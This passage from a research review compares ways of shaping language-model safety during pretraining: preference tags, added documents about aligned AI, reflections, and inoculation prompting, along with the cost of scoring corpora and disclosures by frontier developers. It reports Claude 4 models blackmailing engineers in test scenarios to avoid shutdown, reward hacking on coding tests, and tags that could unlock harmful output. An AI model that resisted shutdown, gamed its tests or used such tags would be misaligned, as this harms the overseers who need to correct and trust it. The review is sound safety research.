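Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Similar Models Learn Differently*, studied a much shorter period of training. They made six copies of a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model that had been pretrained on 49 billion tokens. They then trained each copy on 500 million more tokens of a single type: ordinary web text, web text from another filter, mathematics, synthetic educational text, writing about how AI should behave, or safety text. The safety text contained harmful scenarios and unsafe draft answers, with critiques and revisions. All six copies then had the same supervised finetuning, which included examples of refusals.

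After supervised finetuning, the web-text and safety-text models scored within about a point of each other on refusals, capability and instruction following. Further training that was not about safety then reduced refusals of harmful requests more in the web-text model. DPO on general preference data lowered its refusal rate by 32.2 points, compared with 24.0 for the safety-text model. Reinforcement learning on a simple arithmetic task, which both models learned equally well, lowered the rates by 16.9 and 6.1 points, respectively.

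General writing about how AI should behave gave no consistent protection, even though it contained more explicit refusals than the safety text did. Mathematics and the other web text didn't help either. Synthetic educational text helped on some tests.

To test whether order mattered, Lu and colleagues trained two more models on the same web text and safety text in opposite orders. DPO reduced refusals on three tests by 2.6, 25.2 and 34.8 points when the safety text came last, and by 12.7, 44.2 and 50.7 points when it came first. Another 500 million tokens of web text removed most of the benefit.

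The effect also depended on how much training had come before. It was 9.1 points when the safety text amounted to about 1% of earlier training. At 0.1% it fell to 3.0 points, which was within the variation between runs, and at about 0.01% it was close to zero. If the effect depends on this share, a frontier developer would need far more safety text than the 219 million unique tokens in this experiment. For the largest *K2-Horizon* model, 1% of its 15.1 trillion pretraining tokens would be about 150 billion tokens, or 8% of its midtraining. However, the late documents in *Alignment Pretraining* had a large effect at about 0.1% of earlier training, so there may be no fixed minimum.

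The model with safety text also refused more harmless requests and lost about 0.9 points of capability. The safety text preserved the model's tendency to refuse, but a separate classifier found at most a weak difference in how harmful the two models' responses were.

### Early or late

Sam and colleagues also varied the starting point in their tests of SafeLM's methods, and they trained one model only on safe text. Under ordinary sampling, that model was the least safe of their base models. Starting the interventions later didn't preserve capability either. Average accuracy on seven benchmarks was 37.2% when interventions began at the start of training, 36.7% when they began after 20% of training, 35.6% when they began after 60%, and 36.1% with safe text only. These differences are small, but accuracy on the factual questions in TriviaQA was 12.7% with the earliest start and 6.0% with safe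 text only.

The table puts their results next to those of the other three studies:

| Study | Added to the corpus | Behaviour tested | Best timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tice and colleagues | Documents about aligned AI | Choices between two actions, after post-training | Throughout, with the very end close behind |
| Minder and colleagues | First-person reflections | Moral dilemmas and the constitution | Throughout |
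| Minder and colleagues | First-person reflections | Resistance to jailbreaks | Midtraining is enough |
| Sam and colleagues | Rewritten pages, refusals and tags | Harmful requests, ordinary sampling | Mostly after 20% or 60% |
| Sam and colleagues | Rewritten pages, refusals and tags | Harmful requests, Safe Beam Search | Mostly from the start |
| Lu and colleagues | Safety critiques | Refusals that survive post-training | Last |

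The studies' results on refusals are fairly consistent. When the model generates text in the ordinary way, interventions in the later part of pretraining work at least as well as earlier ones. The exception is Safe Beam Search, which relies on the tag.

The results also support keeping the text in the data near the end of training. In the three studies that tested an early start, the intervention continued until the end of pretraining or midtraining. Only Lu and colleagues tested safety text that came early and then stopped. When they reversed the order in their experiment this way, most of the text's effect was lost.

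The results differ on broader choices. In one study, late documents were enough to change answers about deception and power-seeking, while in another, late reflections did nothing for similar dilemmas. This may be because the documents were close to the test. A model can learn the right answer to a familiar question from a few hundred million tokens, but it may need longer practice to apply principles to unfamiliar dilemmas. The studies also differ in the form of the text and in post-training, and nobody has tried both kinds of text in the same model.

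### What each method requires

| | Good/bad tags | Added documents | Reflections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring the corpus | All of it | None | All of it |
| Writing new text | None | 0.5 to 5.5 billion tokens | 2.7 billion tokens |
| Special tokens | Two tags | None | One, to open the assistant's turn |
| Changes to training code | None | None | Later text must ignore the reflection |
| Generation | Tag in the prompt, "bad" tag blocked | Unchanged | Special token opens each answer |
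| Post-training | Must preserve the meaning of the tags | Unchanged | Answers must match the reflections |

Added documents are the easiest to adopt. Developers already mix synthetic text into midtraining, so a set of documents about AI behaviour is just one more source. If it doesn't work, they can remove it and repeat the stage. Tags affect every later stage, so the people who prepare the finetuning data, run the reinforcement learning and serve the finished model all have to handle them consistently.

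Reflections require most of the work of both methods. Minder and colleagues needed about 13,000 GPU-hours to write theirs, about twice the 6,300 it took to pretrain the larger model. The compute needed to write reflections depends on the number of documents, not the size of the model trained on them, so it would be a much smaller share of the total for a large model trained on the same text.

A scorer can tag any text in the corpus, whereas people writing added documents have to anticipate the relevant situations, and the experiment with fiction suggests that loosely related examples help much less. Tags also let the developer control the model's behaviour at the time of use, for example to generate harmful text for testing a filter. The advantage of added documents is that they make the preferred behaviour the default, so no one has to supply the right tag.

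## What frontier developers have disclosed, from PaLM 2 to 2026

Researchers have mostly tested preference tags on small models that they trained for the purpose. But Google put control tokens for toxicity in part of the pretraining text for PaLM 2, a commercial flagship model announced in May 2023. Much less is public about later frontier models, and most of it concerns Anthropic.

### PaLM 2's control tokens

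In the conclusion of their 2023 paper, Korbak and colleagues cite PaLM 2 as follow-up work that got good results for toxicity with control tokens in only a fraction of the pretraining data. Synced's May 2023 news article *Google’s PaLM 2 Technical Report Details the New Model Family’s Research Advances* adds that the tokens allow control over toxicity when the finished model generates text, with no additional overhead. That fits conditional pretraining, where the developer only has to put a tag in the prompt and needs no second model to check the output.

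Google's product page, *PaLM 2*, comes closest to describing conditional pretraining with the phrase "built-in control over toxic generation", in a paragraph on new capabilities. Its paragraph on pretraining data covers the removal of duplicates and an analysis of how the text represents people, but does not mention tokens.

These three accounts are compatible, but they omit the size of the fraction, the scorer, the number of toxicity levels and the size of the improvement. They also leave unclear whether Google's products used a low-toxicity token by default. Korbak and colleagues advocated the method, so their "good results" is a favorable summary, and they give no figure. None of the accounts covers Gemini, which succeeded PaLM 2, so Google may have kept the tokens or dropped them.

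Google trained its flagship model PaLM 2 with such tokens and still released it as an improvement on PaLM. Outsiders can't tell whether the tokens reduced its capability, because there is no public comparison with an untagged version.

### Anthropic's accounts of its training data

Anthropic publishes a document called a system card with each new model. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 has more than 190 pages, but only one paragraph covers the training data. That paragraph lists public web text, public and private datasets and synthetic data from other models, mentions "several data cleaning and filtering methods, including deduplication and classification", and then describes Anthropic's web crawler. The passage in the *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 is similar, with slightly more detail on sources, such as data from users who had opted in. Neither passage mentions tags.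 When the card for the Claude 4 models came out in May 2025, the software developer Simon Willison wrote, in *System Card* (2025), that it began with "the expected vague description of the training data".

A developer that rates documents with a classifier can use the scores to delete a document, sample it less often or tag it. Anthropic lists classification among its cleaning and filtering methods, which suggests deletion but doesn't rule out the other two.

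Article 53(1)(d) of the EU's AI Act separately requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, using a template from the EU's AI Office. The duty took effect in August 2025, and the office has been able to enforce it since August 2026. The aim is to make training data more transparent and to help people exercise their rights, especially in copyright and data protection, according to *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026). The template therefore focuses on where the data came from, and it has no field for marks that a developer added to the text.

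Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 has three entries that come close to the subject:

- The description of the text, which totals more than 10 trillion tokens, includes "prompts and preference data used during reinforcement learning". The description of the images uses the same words. The summary mentions no other preference data, and reinforcement learning belongs to post-training.
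- The measures against illegal content are "active filtering, scoring, moderation, and blocking". Anthropic therefore scores at least some of its text, but here it does so to remove material.
- An optional field invites any other relevant information about data processing. Anthropic's answer is "Not applicable".

The last answer doesn't amount to a denial, because Anthropic clearly didn't use the optional field to list every processing step. The summary also leaves out deduplication, which the system card confirms for the same model. The law firm Slaughter and May describes the template as a minimum that providers may exceed.

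Anthropic's researchers have been more open about how they train Claude to behave. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) investigated why Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed engineers in fictional scenarios to avoid being shut down. They mainly blame gaps in safety training, which then consisted mostly of ordinary chats and had no examples of tool use. They think that in situations the training didn't cover, the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining, including science fiction about badly behaved AI.

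Conditional pretraining is meant to deal with this kind of leftover from web text, but Anthropic dealt with it by adding training documents. Its researchers further trained models on synthetic documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement of the values it wants the model to have) and on stories about AI systems that behave admirably. With a large set of these documents, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. The improvement from such documents lasted through reinforcement learning.

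Even 14 million tokens of stories that were not about blackmail or the other test scenarios significantly reduced misaligned behaviour. This is more encouraging than the result in *Alignment Pretraining*, where stories helped much less than documents written to match the test. One possible reason is that Claude models are probably much larger and generalise better.

Kutasov and colleagues write that Anthropic aligns Claude through documents of this kind, supervised finetuning on high-quality answers, and reinforcement learning in varied environments. Their list does not include tags. It may be incomplete, since they also mention more routine improvements to the training data, but it is the best evidence on Anthropic's approach because it describes how the company addresses the problem that tags are meant to solve.

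The researchers also tried filtering about 10,000 training conversations in which the model faced temptations similar to those in the test. When they kept only the conversations in which a language-model judge found that the assistant had resisted, the misalignment rate fell only from 22% to 15%. Selecting conversations by their scores from the preference model used in Anthropic's RLHF worked even less well. The researchers think the preference model of the time was a poor measure of appropriate behaviour in such situations. A developer who wanted to tag text for more than toxicity might well have started with a similar preference model.

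### Grades for the other developers

The AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin has found 80 of the summaries that EU law requires. The AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* grades 64 of them from A+ to F, once for transparency and once for usefulness. These are the grades for a selection of models:

| Developer | Model | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | C+ | D+ |
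| Google | Gemini 3 Pro | C+ | C |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5 | C | D+ |
| Meta | Muse Spark | C | D+ |
| xAI | Grok 4.5 | C | C |
| Mistral | Mistral Large 3 | C | C |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V4 | D+ | D+ |
| NVIDIA | Nemotron 3 and 3.5 | B | C+ |
| Swiss AI Initiative | Apertus | A | A+ |

The lab also found no summary for 46 models that it believes need one, including Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.6 Flash.

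These grades measure how informative the summaries are about the training data. Even a summary with top marks could omit preference tags, because the template has no field for them. The grades therefore can't show whether OpenAI, Meta, xAI, Mistral or DeepSeek uses such tags, or whether Google has used them since PaLM 2. The common assumption that these developers don't use them may well be right, but less evidence supports it than supports the same assumption about Anthropic.

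StepFun, an open-weight developer, had both source tags and quality scores for Step 3.5 Flash, but it reported using the scores only to select web pages. NVIDIA's researchers have published experiments with quality labels, but this doesn't mean that NVIDIA used such labels in its released models.

### Recipes that outsiders can inspect

Anyone can check a fully open model such as Olmo 3 for preference tags. Its developers published the training data and code as well as the weights, so the text can be searched for repeated markers in front of sentences or documents. The vocabulary can be searched too, because a control token normally has its own entry. Olmo 3 is not known to use preference tags.

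Outsiders can check for conditional pretraining less reliably when a developer releases a model's weights but not its training data. The tokenizer's vocabulary may not reveal a tag, because the developer can write it in ordinary words, such as "Quality Score: 5", or use a spare vocabulary entry with an uninformative name. Outsiders could put suspected tags before prompts and see whether the output changes. But this test works best on a base model, since post-training without the tag may have weakened its effect, and a developer may release only the post-trained model.

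Even a complete search would show only whether one open project, Olmo 3, used preference tags. OpenAI or Google may have chosen differently.

### Inoculation prompting in Claude's post-training

Anthropic has disclosed that it uses a related technique, inoculation prompting, in post-training. It addresses reward hacking, in which a model earns a reward without doing the task as intended, for instance by writing a program that only returns the expected test answers. A model rewarded for cheating on tests may also start to behave badly elsewhere. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) write in *Claude's Constitution* that training Claude even on narrow behaviour often has broad effects on its understanding of who it is.

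Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, tested the technique in supervised finetuning, with these steps:

1. Take training examples that teach a useful skill together with a bad habit, such as programs that cheat on their tests.
2. Add an instruction to every training prompt that asks for the bad habit, such as "hard-code the solution to pass the tests".
3. Finetune the model on these examples.
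4. Use the finished model with ordinary prompts, without the instruction.

In all four settings, the model learned less of the bad habit and nearly as much of the skill. One setting used mathematics problems in which the user's guess was always right. The aim was for the model to learn the mathematics without learning to agree with users who are wrong.

The researchers think the instruction works because it leaves the model with less to learn. For illustration, suppose a model has a 1% chance of producing a particular cheating program when given an ordinary prompt. The training loss on that example is −log 0.01, or about 4.6, and finetuning will push the probability up. If the instruction already raises the probability to 90%, the loss is only −log 0.9, or about 0.1, so training changes the model little. Consistent with this, instructions that made the original model misbehave more often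 also tended to protect it better, though the relationship was noisy. However, some instructions worked with a base model even though they had not made it cheat beforehand, presumably because the base model was poor at following instructions.

Inoculation prompting and conditional pretraining both train a model on undesirable text in a context that labels it, so that the behaviour stays tied to that context. But they differ in several ways:

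| | Conditional pretraining | Inoculation prompting |
|---|---|---|
| Stage | Pretraining | Post-training |
| Label | A token whose meaning the model has to learn | An instruction the model usually understands already |
| What gets the label | Each piece of text, according to its score | Every prompt in a set prone to the problem |
| In use | "Good" tag in the prompt | No label |

A model trained with inoculation prompting needs no label once it is finished, so people who serve it or build on it don't have to know the technique was used. The technique also doesn't require scoring individual examples, but the developer has to know in advance which behaviour to ask for. Wichers and colleagues also report that it sometimes made the model more willing to comply with harmful prompts, and that longer training sometimes weakened the protection.

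In the card for Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic reports that it has used inoculation prompting on "a significant subset" of its coding environments since it trained Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4. During reinforcement learning, in which the model generates its own attempts, the prompt presents reward hacking as acceptable in that environment. One prompt encouraged the model to maximise its performance on objective grading criteria. When Anthropic examined the model's internal activations, a feature labelled "AI goal-directed behavior and instrumental convergence" was active very often on this prompt. (Instrumental convergence is the idea that AI systems with very different goals would seek the same means, such as power.) It is unclear what this implies for the model's behaviour on other prompts.

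The card doesn't compare models trained with and without inoculation prompting. Claude Opus 4.5 cheated on 0% of a set of coding tasks chosen because earlier models had often cheated on them, compared with 14% for Claude Opus 4.1. But Anthropic had adopted inoculation prompting before it released Opus 4.1, so the technique alone is unlikely to explain the difference. These rates also don't measure whether the technique does what Anthropic uses it for, which is to stop whatever cheating remains in training from affecting other behaviour.

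### How much silence can show

A developer's denial that it uses conditional pretraining, its silence, and a public recipe without tags are different kinds of evidence. A denial would be direct evidence if the developer is honest, and others can check a public recipe. Anthropic's descriptions of its training data contain neither a denial nor a full recipe, so for Claude we have only Anthropic's silence on the question.

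How much silence tells us depends on how likely a developer would be to mention tags if it used them. Let u be the probability, before reading any documents, that a developer uses preference tags, and let s be the probability that a developer who uses them doesn't mention them. If developers who don't use tags never mention them either, then

p(uses tags | silent) = u · s / (u · s + 1 − u)

Suppose u is 20%. If developers usually mention their tags (s = 0.2), silence lowers the probability to about 5%. If they rarely mention them (s = 0.9), silence lowers it only to about 18%.

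PaLM 2's product page suggests that s can be high, because the model had control tokens and the page did not mention them. A product page is less technical than a system card, but the paragraphs on training data in Anthropic's system cards are not much more detailed.

Inoculation prompting is another example of how a research post can give an outdated picture of what its authors' own company does. In October 2025, Wichers and colleagues, who included Anthropic staff, wrote that they had studied it only in supervised finetuning and left reinforcement learning to future work, although they cited reinforcement learning results from a separate paper led by their co-author Ariana Azarbal. Their post didn't mention Anthropic's own use. A month later, Anthropic disclosed in the Claude Opus 4.5 system card that it had been using the technique in reinforcement learning since it trained models released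 in May.

There are also reasons to put s lower for Anthropic. The company describes its alignment methods at some length, and researchers there helped write the 2023 paper on conditional pretraining. If Claude's pretraining text had preference tags, *Teaching Claude Why* would have been an obvious place to mention them, because much of it deals with habits left over from pretraining. Anthropic also mentions filtering in its cards, so it doesn't keep every step of data processing secret.

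Several documents that don't mention tags aren't much stronger evidence against their use than one, if they all come from the same developer. The training-data paragraphs for Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Opus 5 share whole sentences, and Anthropic probably wrote the second by editing the first. If the company had a policy of not discussing tags, both paragraphs would leave them out even if Anthropic used them.

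The EU template could provide better evidence if it included a field on whether developers mark their training text by quality or harmfulness, since they would then have to disclose this for each new model. According to the AI Accountability Lab, the AI Office intends to revise the template over time.

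## The cost of scoring and tagging a frontier-sized corpus

Conditional pretraining takes more compute than standard pretraining because the developer has to run a scorer over the text and then train on the extra tokens that the tags take up. For a large model, each of these usually takes a few per cent of the training compute or less. Accurate labels are harder to get, because severely harmful documents are rare and a scorer meant to detect them can flag mostly harmless ones.

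### The ratio of scoring to training

By a common rule of thumb, a language model needs about 2 operations per parameter to read one token, because each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition. Training also needs a backward pass, which works out how to adjust each parameter and costs about twice as much as reading. That makes about 6 operations per parameter for each token. For a scorer with S parameters, a model with M parameters and a corpus of T tokens,

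scoring cost / training cost = (2 · S · T) / (6 · M · T) = S / (3 · M)

The size of the corpus cancels out. For a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only part of its network for each token, M is the number of parameters active per token.

The training half of the rule fits the GPU-hours that Minder and colleagues reported fairly well. It predicts that their 3-billion-parameter model, trained on 500 billion tokens, should take 8.8 times as much compute as their 1.7-billion-parameter model, trained on 100 billion tokens. The larger run took 6,300 GPU-hours and the smaller took 790, a factor of 8.0.

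The ratio varies enormously with the size of the model:

| Scorer | Model | Scoring cost as a share of training cost |
|---|---|---|
| 124 million parameters | 124 million (the 2023 toxicity models) | 33% |
| 7 billion | 1.7 billion (SafeLM) | 137% |
| 7 billion | 11 billion active (the size of Step 3.5 Flash) | 21% |
| 7 billion | 40 billion active | 6% |
| 7 billion | 400 billion active | 0.6% |

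Korbak and colleagues say that scoring takes little compute compared with pretraining, because the scorer can be much smaller than the model and can run at reduced numerical precision. That is right for a large model, but in their own toxicity experiment the scorer and the model were the same size. For SafeLM, scoring took more compute than training if its 7-billion-parameter scorer read as much text as the model trained on.

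When the 2023 paper came out, a commenter online estimated that scoring the whole dataset with a model of the previous generation would take about 10% as much compute as pretraining. The formula gives 10% for a scorer with 30% of the new model's parameters, or 120 billion for a model with 400 billion. The commenter added that a smaller classifier would take much less compute, as the table shows.

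Another commenter thought the method looked expensive next to finetuning. The researchers replied that a developer pays for the annotations once and can reuse them in many training runs, whereas reinforcement learning from human feedback needs new scores for each run because the model keeps generating new text. Reuse saves the most when successive models train on much the same web pages. A developer that stores the numerical scores as well as the tags can also change the threshold without running the scorer again. But a new definition of harm requires new scores, and a model trained on the old tags would need retraining, which costs far more than rescoring.

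The formula also assumes that the scorer only reads. SafeLM's language-model scorer had to write a short reason and a score for each text, and writing uses hardware much less efficiently than reading because the model produces one token at a time. The model that wrote Minder and colleagues' reflections used only 5% to 15% of the GPUs' theoretical capacity while generating text, compared with about 40% during pretraining. This inefficiency matters more for reflections because they are longer than scores, but a developer with trillions of tokens to score would still want a classifier that outputs a number directly.

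Written output can also be malformed. Maini and colleagues found that about a quarter of the answers from the small Llama models they tried were not in the required format. They fixed this by writing the start of the answer for the model, which left it no room to reason before answering.

Scoring single sentences can take more compute if the scorer needs context. A scorer that reads the 200 tokens before each 20-token sentence processes 220 tokens to score 20, which multiplies the compute by 11 and raises the 0.6% in the table to about 6.4%. A scorer that reads the document once and gives a score at the end of each sentence would avoid this repetition. Korbak and colleagues avoided it by scoring each sentence alone, but without context the scorer can't distinguish an insult from a quotation of one.

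### Hours for 15 trillion tokens

Minder and colleagues also provide a measured cost for scoring. They ran the SafeLM group's published classifier over a pool of 1.15 trillion tokens, from which they later drew their training corpus, and it took about 579 GPU-hours. At the same rate, 15 trillion tokens would take

579 · 15 / 1.15 ≈ 7,600 GPU-hours

This figure is probably too low for a corpus with little repetition. The pool's creators had deliberately repeated the better documents, so many appeared two to seven times. The researchers scored each document once within each file and copied the score to its duplicates, so the classifier read fewer than 1.15 trillion tokens. In the worst case, where every document appeared seven times in the same file, the corrected figure would be about 53,000 GPU-hours.

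Scaling up the 6,300 GPU-hours used to train the 3-billion-parameter model gives about 2.5 million GPU-hours for a model with 40 billion active parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens, and about 25 million for one with 400 billion active parameters. Scoring would therefore take 0.3% to 2% as many GPU-hours as training for the smaller model, and 0.03% to 0.2% for the larger. These percentages are lower than most in the table because the classifier has far fewer than 7 billion parameters.

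The amount of text to score depends on when the developer runs the scorer. Developers often train on between 5 and more than 50 trillion tokens, and they gather and filter 10 to 20 times as much text as they use, according to *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training* (Lambert, 2026), a set of lecture slides. Scoring everything gathered for a 15-trillion-token corpus would take 76,000 to 151,000 GPU-hours at the measured rate. But only the text the model trains on needs tags, so the developer can score what is left after the other filters. Minder and colleagues scored more than twice as much text as they used, so scoring cost about 9% as much as pretraining the 3-billion-parameter model. Scoring only the half-trillion tokens they used would have cost about 4%.

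### The length of the tags

Each tag is also a token the model must process. Adding one tag to every 20-token sentence would increase a 15-trillion-token corpus by 5%, or 750 billion tokens, more than the 500 billion Minder and colleagues used to train their larger model. A developer with a fixed compute budget would have to train on slightly less text.

This overhead is the same percentage for every model, whereas the relative cost of scoring falls as the model grows. With a scorer of S parameters and sentences of L tokens, the two are equal when

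S / (3 · M) = 1 / L, or M = S · L / 3

For a 7-billion-parameter scorer and 20-token sentences, this gives a model size of about 47 billion parameters. Above that size, the tags take more compute than the scoring. For a model with 400 billion active parameters, they take nearly nine times as much.

A developer can shorten the tagged text in several ways:

| Placement of tags | Extra tokens |
|---|---|
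| Before every 20-token sentence | 5% |
| Before every 20-token sentence in a tenth of the corpus | 0.5% |
| At 5% of positions, in harmful documents only | about 0.3% |
| Before every 1,000-token document | 0.1% |

Tagging whole documents is the cheapest option, but Korbak and colleagues found that tagging sentences worked substantially better, so the saving could make the model less safe. The third row uses SafeLM's insertion rate and the 5.5% of tokens that came from documents Minder and colleagues treated as harmful.

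Tagging only part of the corpus reduces the compute needed for both scoring and tagging, since the untagged text needs no scores. With a 7-billion-parameter scorer and a 400-billion-parameter model, scoring and tagging the sentences in a tenth of the text would add about 0.56% to the training compute. PaLM 2 also had tags on only part of its data, but the tenth is an illustrative figure.

How annotations fit into the training data can matter more than their length. Instead of tags, Minder and colleagues inserted reflections that added only 0.55% to the text. But they placed each annotated document in its own window of about 2,000 tokens, and the average document filled only half of it. Roughly 9% of all the positions the model processed were therefore empty. Documents with single-token tags don't need separate windows, because a developer can pack them together like any other text.

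### How often "severe" means severe

Cheap scoring is of little use if the scores are wrong. Minder and colleagues checked the SafeLM classifier by having Claude Opus 4.6, a much more capable model, score samples of the documents it had flagged. The shares below count each duplicated document once per file:

| Classifier's score | Share of documents | Result of the audit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | 95.3% | Not audited |
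| 3 | 2.7% | 85% got a lower score |
| 4 | 1.0% | 98% got a lower score |
| 5 (severe) | 1.0% | 2.7% confirmed as severe, 61% benign |

The last row is based on 975 documents, so the audit confirmed only about 26 of them as severe. Typical false alarms were website registration records, search-engine spam, lists of piracy keywords, chemical safety data sheets, and source code.

A classifier can label nearly every document correctly and still have a precision of only 2.7%. Out of 100,000 documents, the classifier marks about 1,000 as severe, of which 27 really are. If those 27 are all the severe documents, it wrongly marked 973 of the other 99,973, an error rate of just under 1%. The false alarms outnumber the correct ones because there are about 3,700 other documents for every severe one.

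In general, if a share b of documents is severe, the classifier catches a share r of those, and it wrongly flags a share f of the rest, then

precision = (b · r) / (b · r + (1 − b) · f)

On a forum where 10% of documents were severe, the same values of r and f would give a precision of about 92%. A developer can't infer a scorer's precision on web text from a test set that contains many harmful examples. To reach 50% precision on the pool that Minder and colleagues scored, the classifier would have to cut its false alarms by a factor of about 36 without missing additional severe documents.

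The SafeLM group also designed the classifier to err toward flagging text, because they wanted to keep as much unsafe text as possible out of their safe training sets. When they trained their larger classifiers, including the one in the audit, they gave unsafe examples 100 times the weight of safe ones. This roughly multiplies the predicted odds that a document is unsafe by 100. A document with a 1% chance of being unsafe, or odds of 1 to 99, gets odds of 100 to 99 and is about as likely as not to be flagged.

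The two models may disagree partly because they apply the scale differently. The SafeLM scoring rules give a 5 to text that discloses personal information without consent, and a website registration record can include the owner's name and address. The classifier may be following those rules when it scores such records, while Claude Opus 4.6 may be applying a more sensible standard. No people rated the audited documents, so "confirmed" only means that a second model agreed.

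For a model with tags, the important cut-off is the one between "good" and "bad". If a developer tagged everything with a score of 3 or more as "bad", at least 62% of the "bad" documents would have scored below 3 in the audit. That is only about 3% of the corpus, but the errors are concentrated in certain kinds of text. The share of any group g in the "good" text is

p(g | good) = p(g) · p(good | g) / p(good)

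Suppose the classifier flags 80% of safety data sheets. Since about 95% of all documents pass, the sheets would be only about a fifth as common in "good" text as in the whole corpus. A model prompted with "good" would then be less likely to write text explaining how to store bleach safely.

The audit provides less information about misses, which matter more for safety than false alarms do. The classifier rarely scored flagged documents too low. Of 1,000 documents with a score of 3 or 4, only 3 were severe. But Minder and colleagues didn't audit documents below the threshold, and such an audit would be laborious because harmful documents are rare. If one unflagged document in 1,000 were harmful, reviewers would have to read about 1,000 documents for each one they found.

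Scoring takes little compute compared with training a large model, so a developer could check the flagged documents with a much larger scorer. If those documents make up 5.5% of the tokens, a scorer with 100 billion active parameters would add about 0.5% to the compute needed to train a model with 400 billion. This would remove many of the false alarms but would not catch documents the first scorer missed. Running the larger scorer on the whole corpus would address both problems and add about 8% to the training compute.

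### Dialects

Some scoring errors affect particular groups of people, and dialect is a well-known source of them in toxicity classifiers. People who label comments without knowing the speaker or the setting can mistake ordinary expressions in African American English for insults. A classifier trained on their labels tends to flag harmless sentences in that dialect more often than similar sentences in other varieties of English.

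The 2023 experiment used a version of Detoxify trained on a dataset designed to reduce unintended bias, especially false alarms on comments that mention identities such as being gay or Muslim. That training doesn't necessarily reduce false alarms on dialect, which are caused by the wording rather than the subject. The SafeLM audit describes false alarms by type of page, so it doesn't show how the SafeLM classifier treats dialects.

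The effect on a tagged model depends heavily on the threshold. With a lenient one, 95% of sentences overall might pass and 90% of those in the dialect, so its share of the "good" text would fall by only about 5%. The 2023 toxicity threshold was so strict that only about 5% of sentences passed. If a slight upward bias in the scores meant that only 1% of sentences in the dialect passed, its share of the "good" text would fall by 80%. (These pass rates for the dialect are invented.)

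Korbak and colleagues expected filtering to amplify social biases, and tags would only partly avoid this. A model trained with tags still learns from the flagged sentences, so it should understand the dialect better than a model that never saw them. But under the "good" tag it would rarely write in the dialect, much like a model trained on filtered text, because it would have seen the dialect mostly after a "bad" tag. For the same reason, a user who writes in the dialect might get answers in a different variety of English, or worse answers.

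A developer can check the scorer for dialect bias before training by comparing its pass rates for harmless text in different dialects. The check needs a few thousand sentences that speakers of each dialect have rated, which costs very little compared with a training run.

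## Explanations for the absence, tested against the evidence

No AI developer is known to have explained publicly why it doesn't use conditional pretraining, and neither is anyone who worked on the 2023 paper. The closest statements concern related questions. A 2021 OpenAI paper on adjusting GPT-3's behaviour by finetuning it on a small set of texts dismissed intervening in pretraining as impractical, but it appeared two years before the first results with preference tags. One advocate of the approach suspects that academic research started slowly because pretraining experiments are expensive and require specialised skills. That may be why the SafeLM paper came 26 months after the 2023 one, but it can't explain the choices of companies that regularly pretrain models.

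The explanations below are therefore inferences, and the absence itself is also an inference, because a developer could be using tags without saying so. Two documented facts help test the explanations. Google put toxicity tokens in part of PaLM 2's pretraining text, so the method could be used in a commercial flagship model in 2023. Anthropic trains Claude on synthetic documents about good behaviour, so a good explanation should also account for why a developer would choose added documents over tags.

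The table ranks the explanations by how well the evidence supports them:

| Explanation | Support | What would confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| Post-training already removes the visible problem | Strong | Tagged and untagged frontier-sized models that behave alike after full post-training |
| Available scores miss what now worries developers | Fairly strong | Tags for deception that bring no benefit because the scorer is poor |
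| Preferences change faster than pretraining runs | Moderate | A developer's account of a run that outdated labels would have spoiled |
| Tags might reduce capability in an expensive run | Moderate | A large-scale comparison that shows a loss, or a developer's statement that it feared one |
| The model keeps a "bad" mode | Weak | A developer that rejected tags after testing this mode |
| Untagged bad text helps post-training | Weak | A developer that keeps such text untagged for this reason |
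| Scoring and tagging take too much compute | Very weak | Measured costs far above the current estimates |
| Developers did not know of the method | Contradicted for Anthropic and Google | Evidence that the teams in charge of pretraining never heard of it |

The first two explanations complement each other. Tags have worked best against toxic text, which developers can suppress in other ways. Developers worry more about other behaviour, for which no public scorer has proved reliable.

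### Post-training removes the visible problem

A developer releases the finished assistant rather than the base model, and different pretraining methods can produce assistants that behave almost identically. In the SafeLM experiments, the standard and safety-pretrained models both complied with less than 2% of harmful requests after safety tuning. A developer who tested them at that point would have seen little benefit from the work on the pretraining text.

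Post-training can also change behaviour that its examples don't cover. Agentic misalignment means harmful actions, such as blackmail, by a model working on its own with tools. Anthropic reports that training on a small set of conversations in which the model advised users about ethical dilemmas reduced agentic misalignment to zero in its tests, even though the conversations involved no tools.

But a low rate on one test can be misleading, because post-training can remove the failures a developer looks for and leave others in place. Kutasov and colleagues found that training on prompts very similar to the blackmail test significantly reduced blackmail but did not improve results on a separate automated assessment.

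If better pretraining mainly shows its value after later finetuning, its importance depends on who does that finetuning:

- Developers of open-weight models can't control what users do with them. A safer base model could limit the damage when someone weakens its refusals by accident. It would do much less against a person who wants harmful output, since that person can set the "bad" tag or train on harmful text.
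- Companies that let customers finetune a hosted model can add safety examples to the customers' data. When Minder and colleagues did this with 3,000 examples, attack success fell back to about 2% even for the standard model.
- Companies that serve only their own finished models can repeat the safety training after any other training. This has a price, because later finetuning often degrades other abilities. Tice and colleagues suggest that developers may want to save the last steps of training for capabilities, which is an argument for dealing with safety earlier.

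For a closed frontier model the third case matters most, and there the advantage of early tags is probably smallest.

The evidence for a lasting advantage is also weaker than it first appeared. An early version of *Alignment Pretraining* reported that, after about 120 million tokens of harmless finetuning, the baseline returned to the misalignment rate of its base model, while the model trained on positive documents became even better aligned. When Tice and colleagues repeated the test with much more data and a slightly different mixture, the pattern disappeared. They now say they were "mostly reading tea leaves" in the earlier result. SafeLM's advantage after finetuning on mathematics still stands, but that result comes from one group's 1.7-billion-parameter models.

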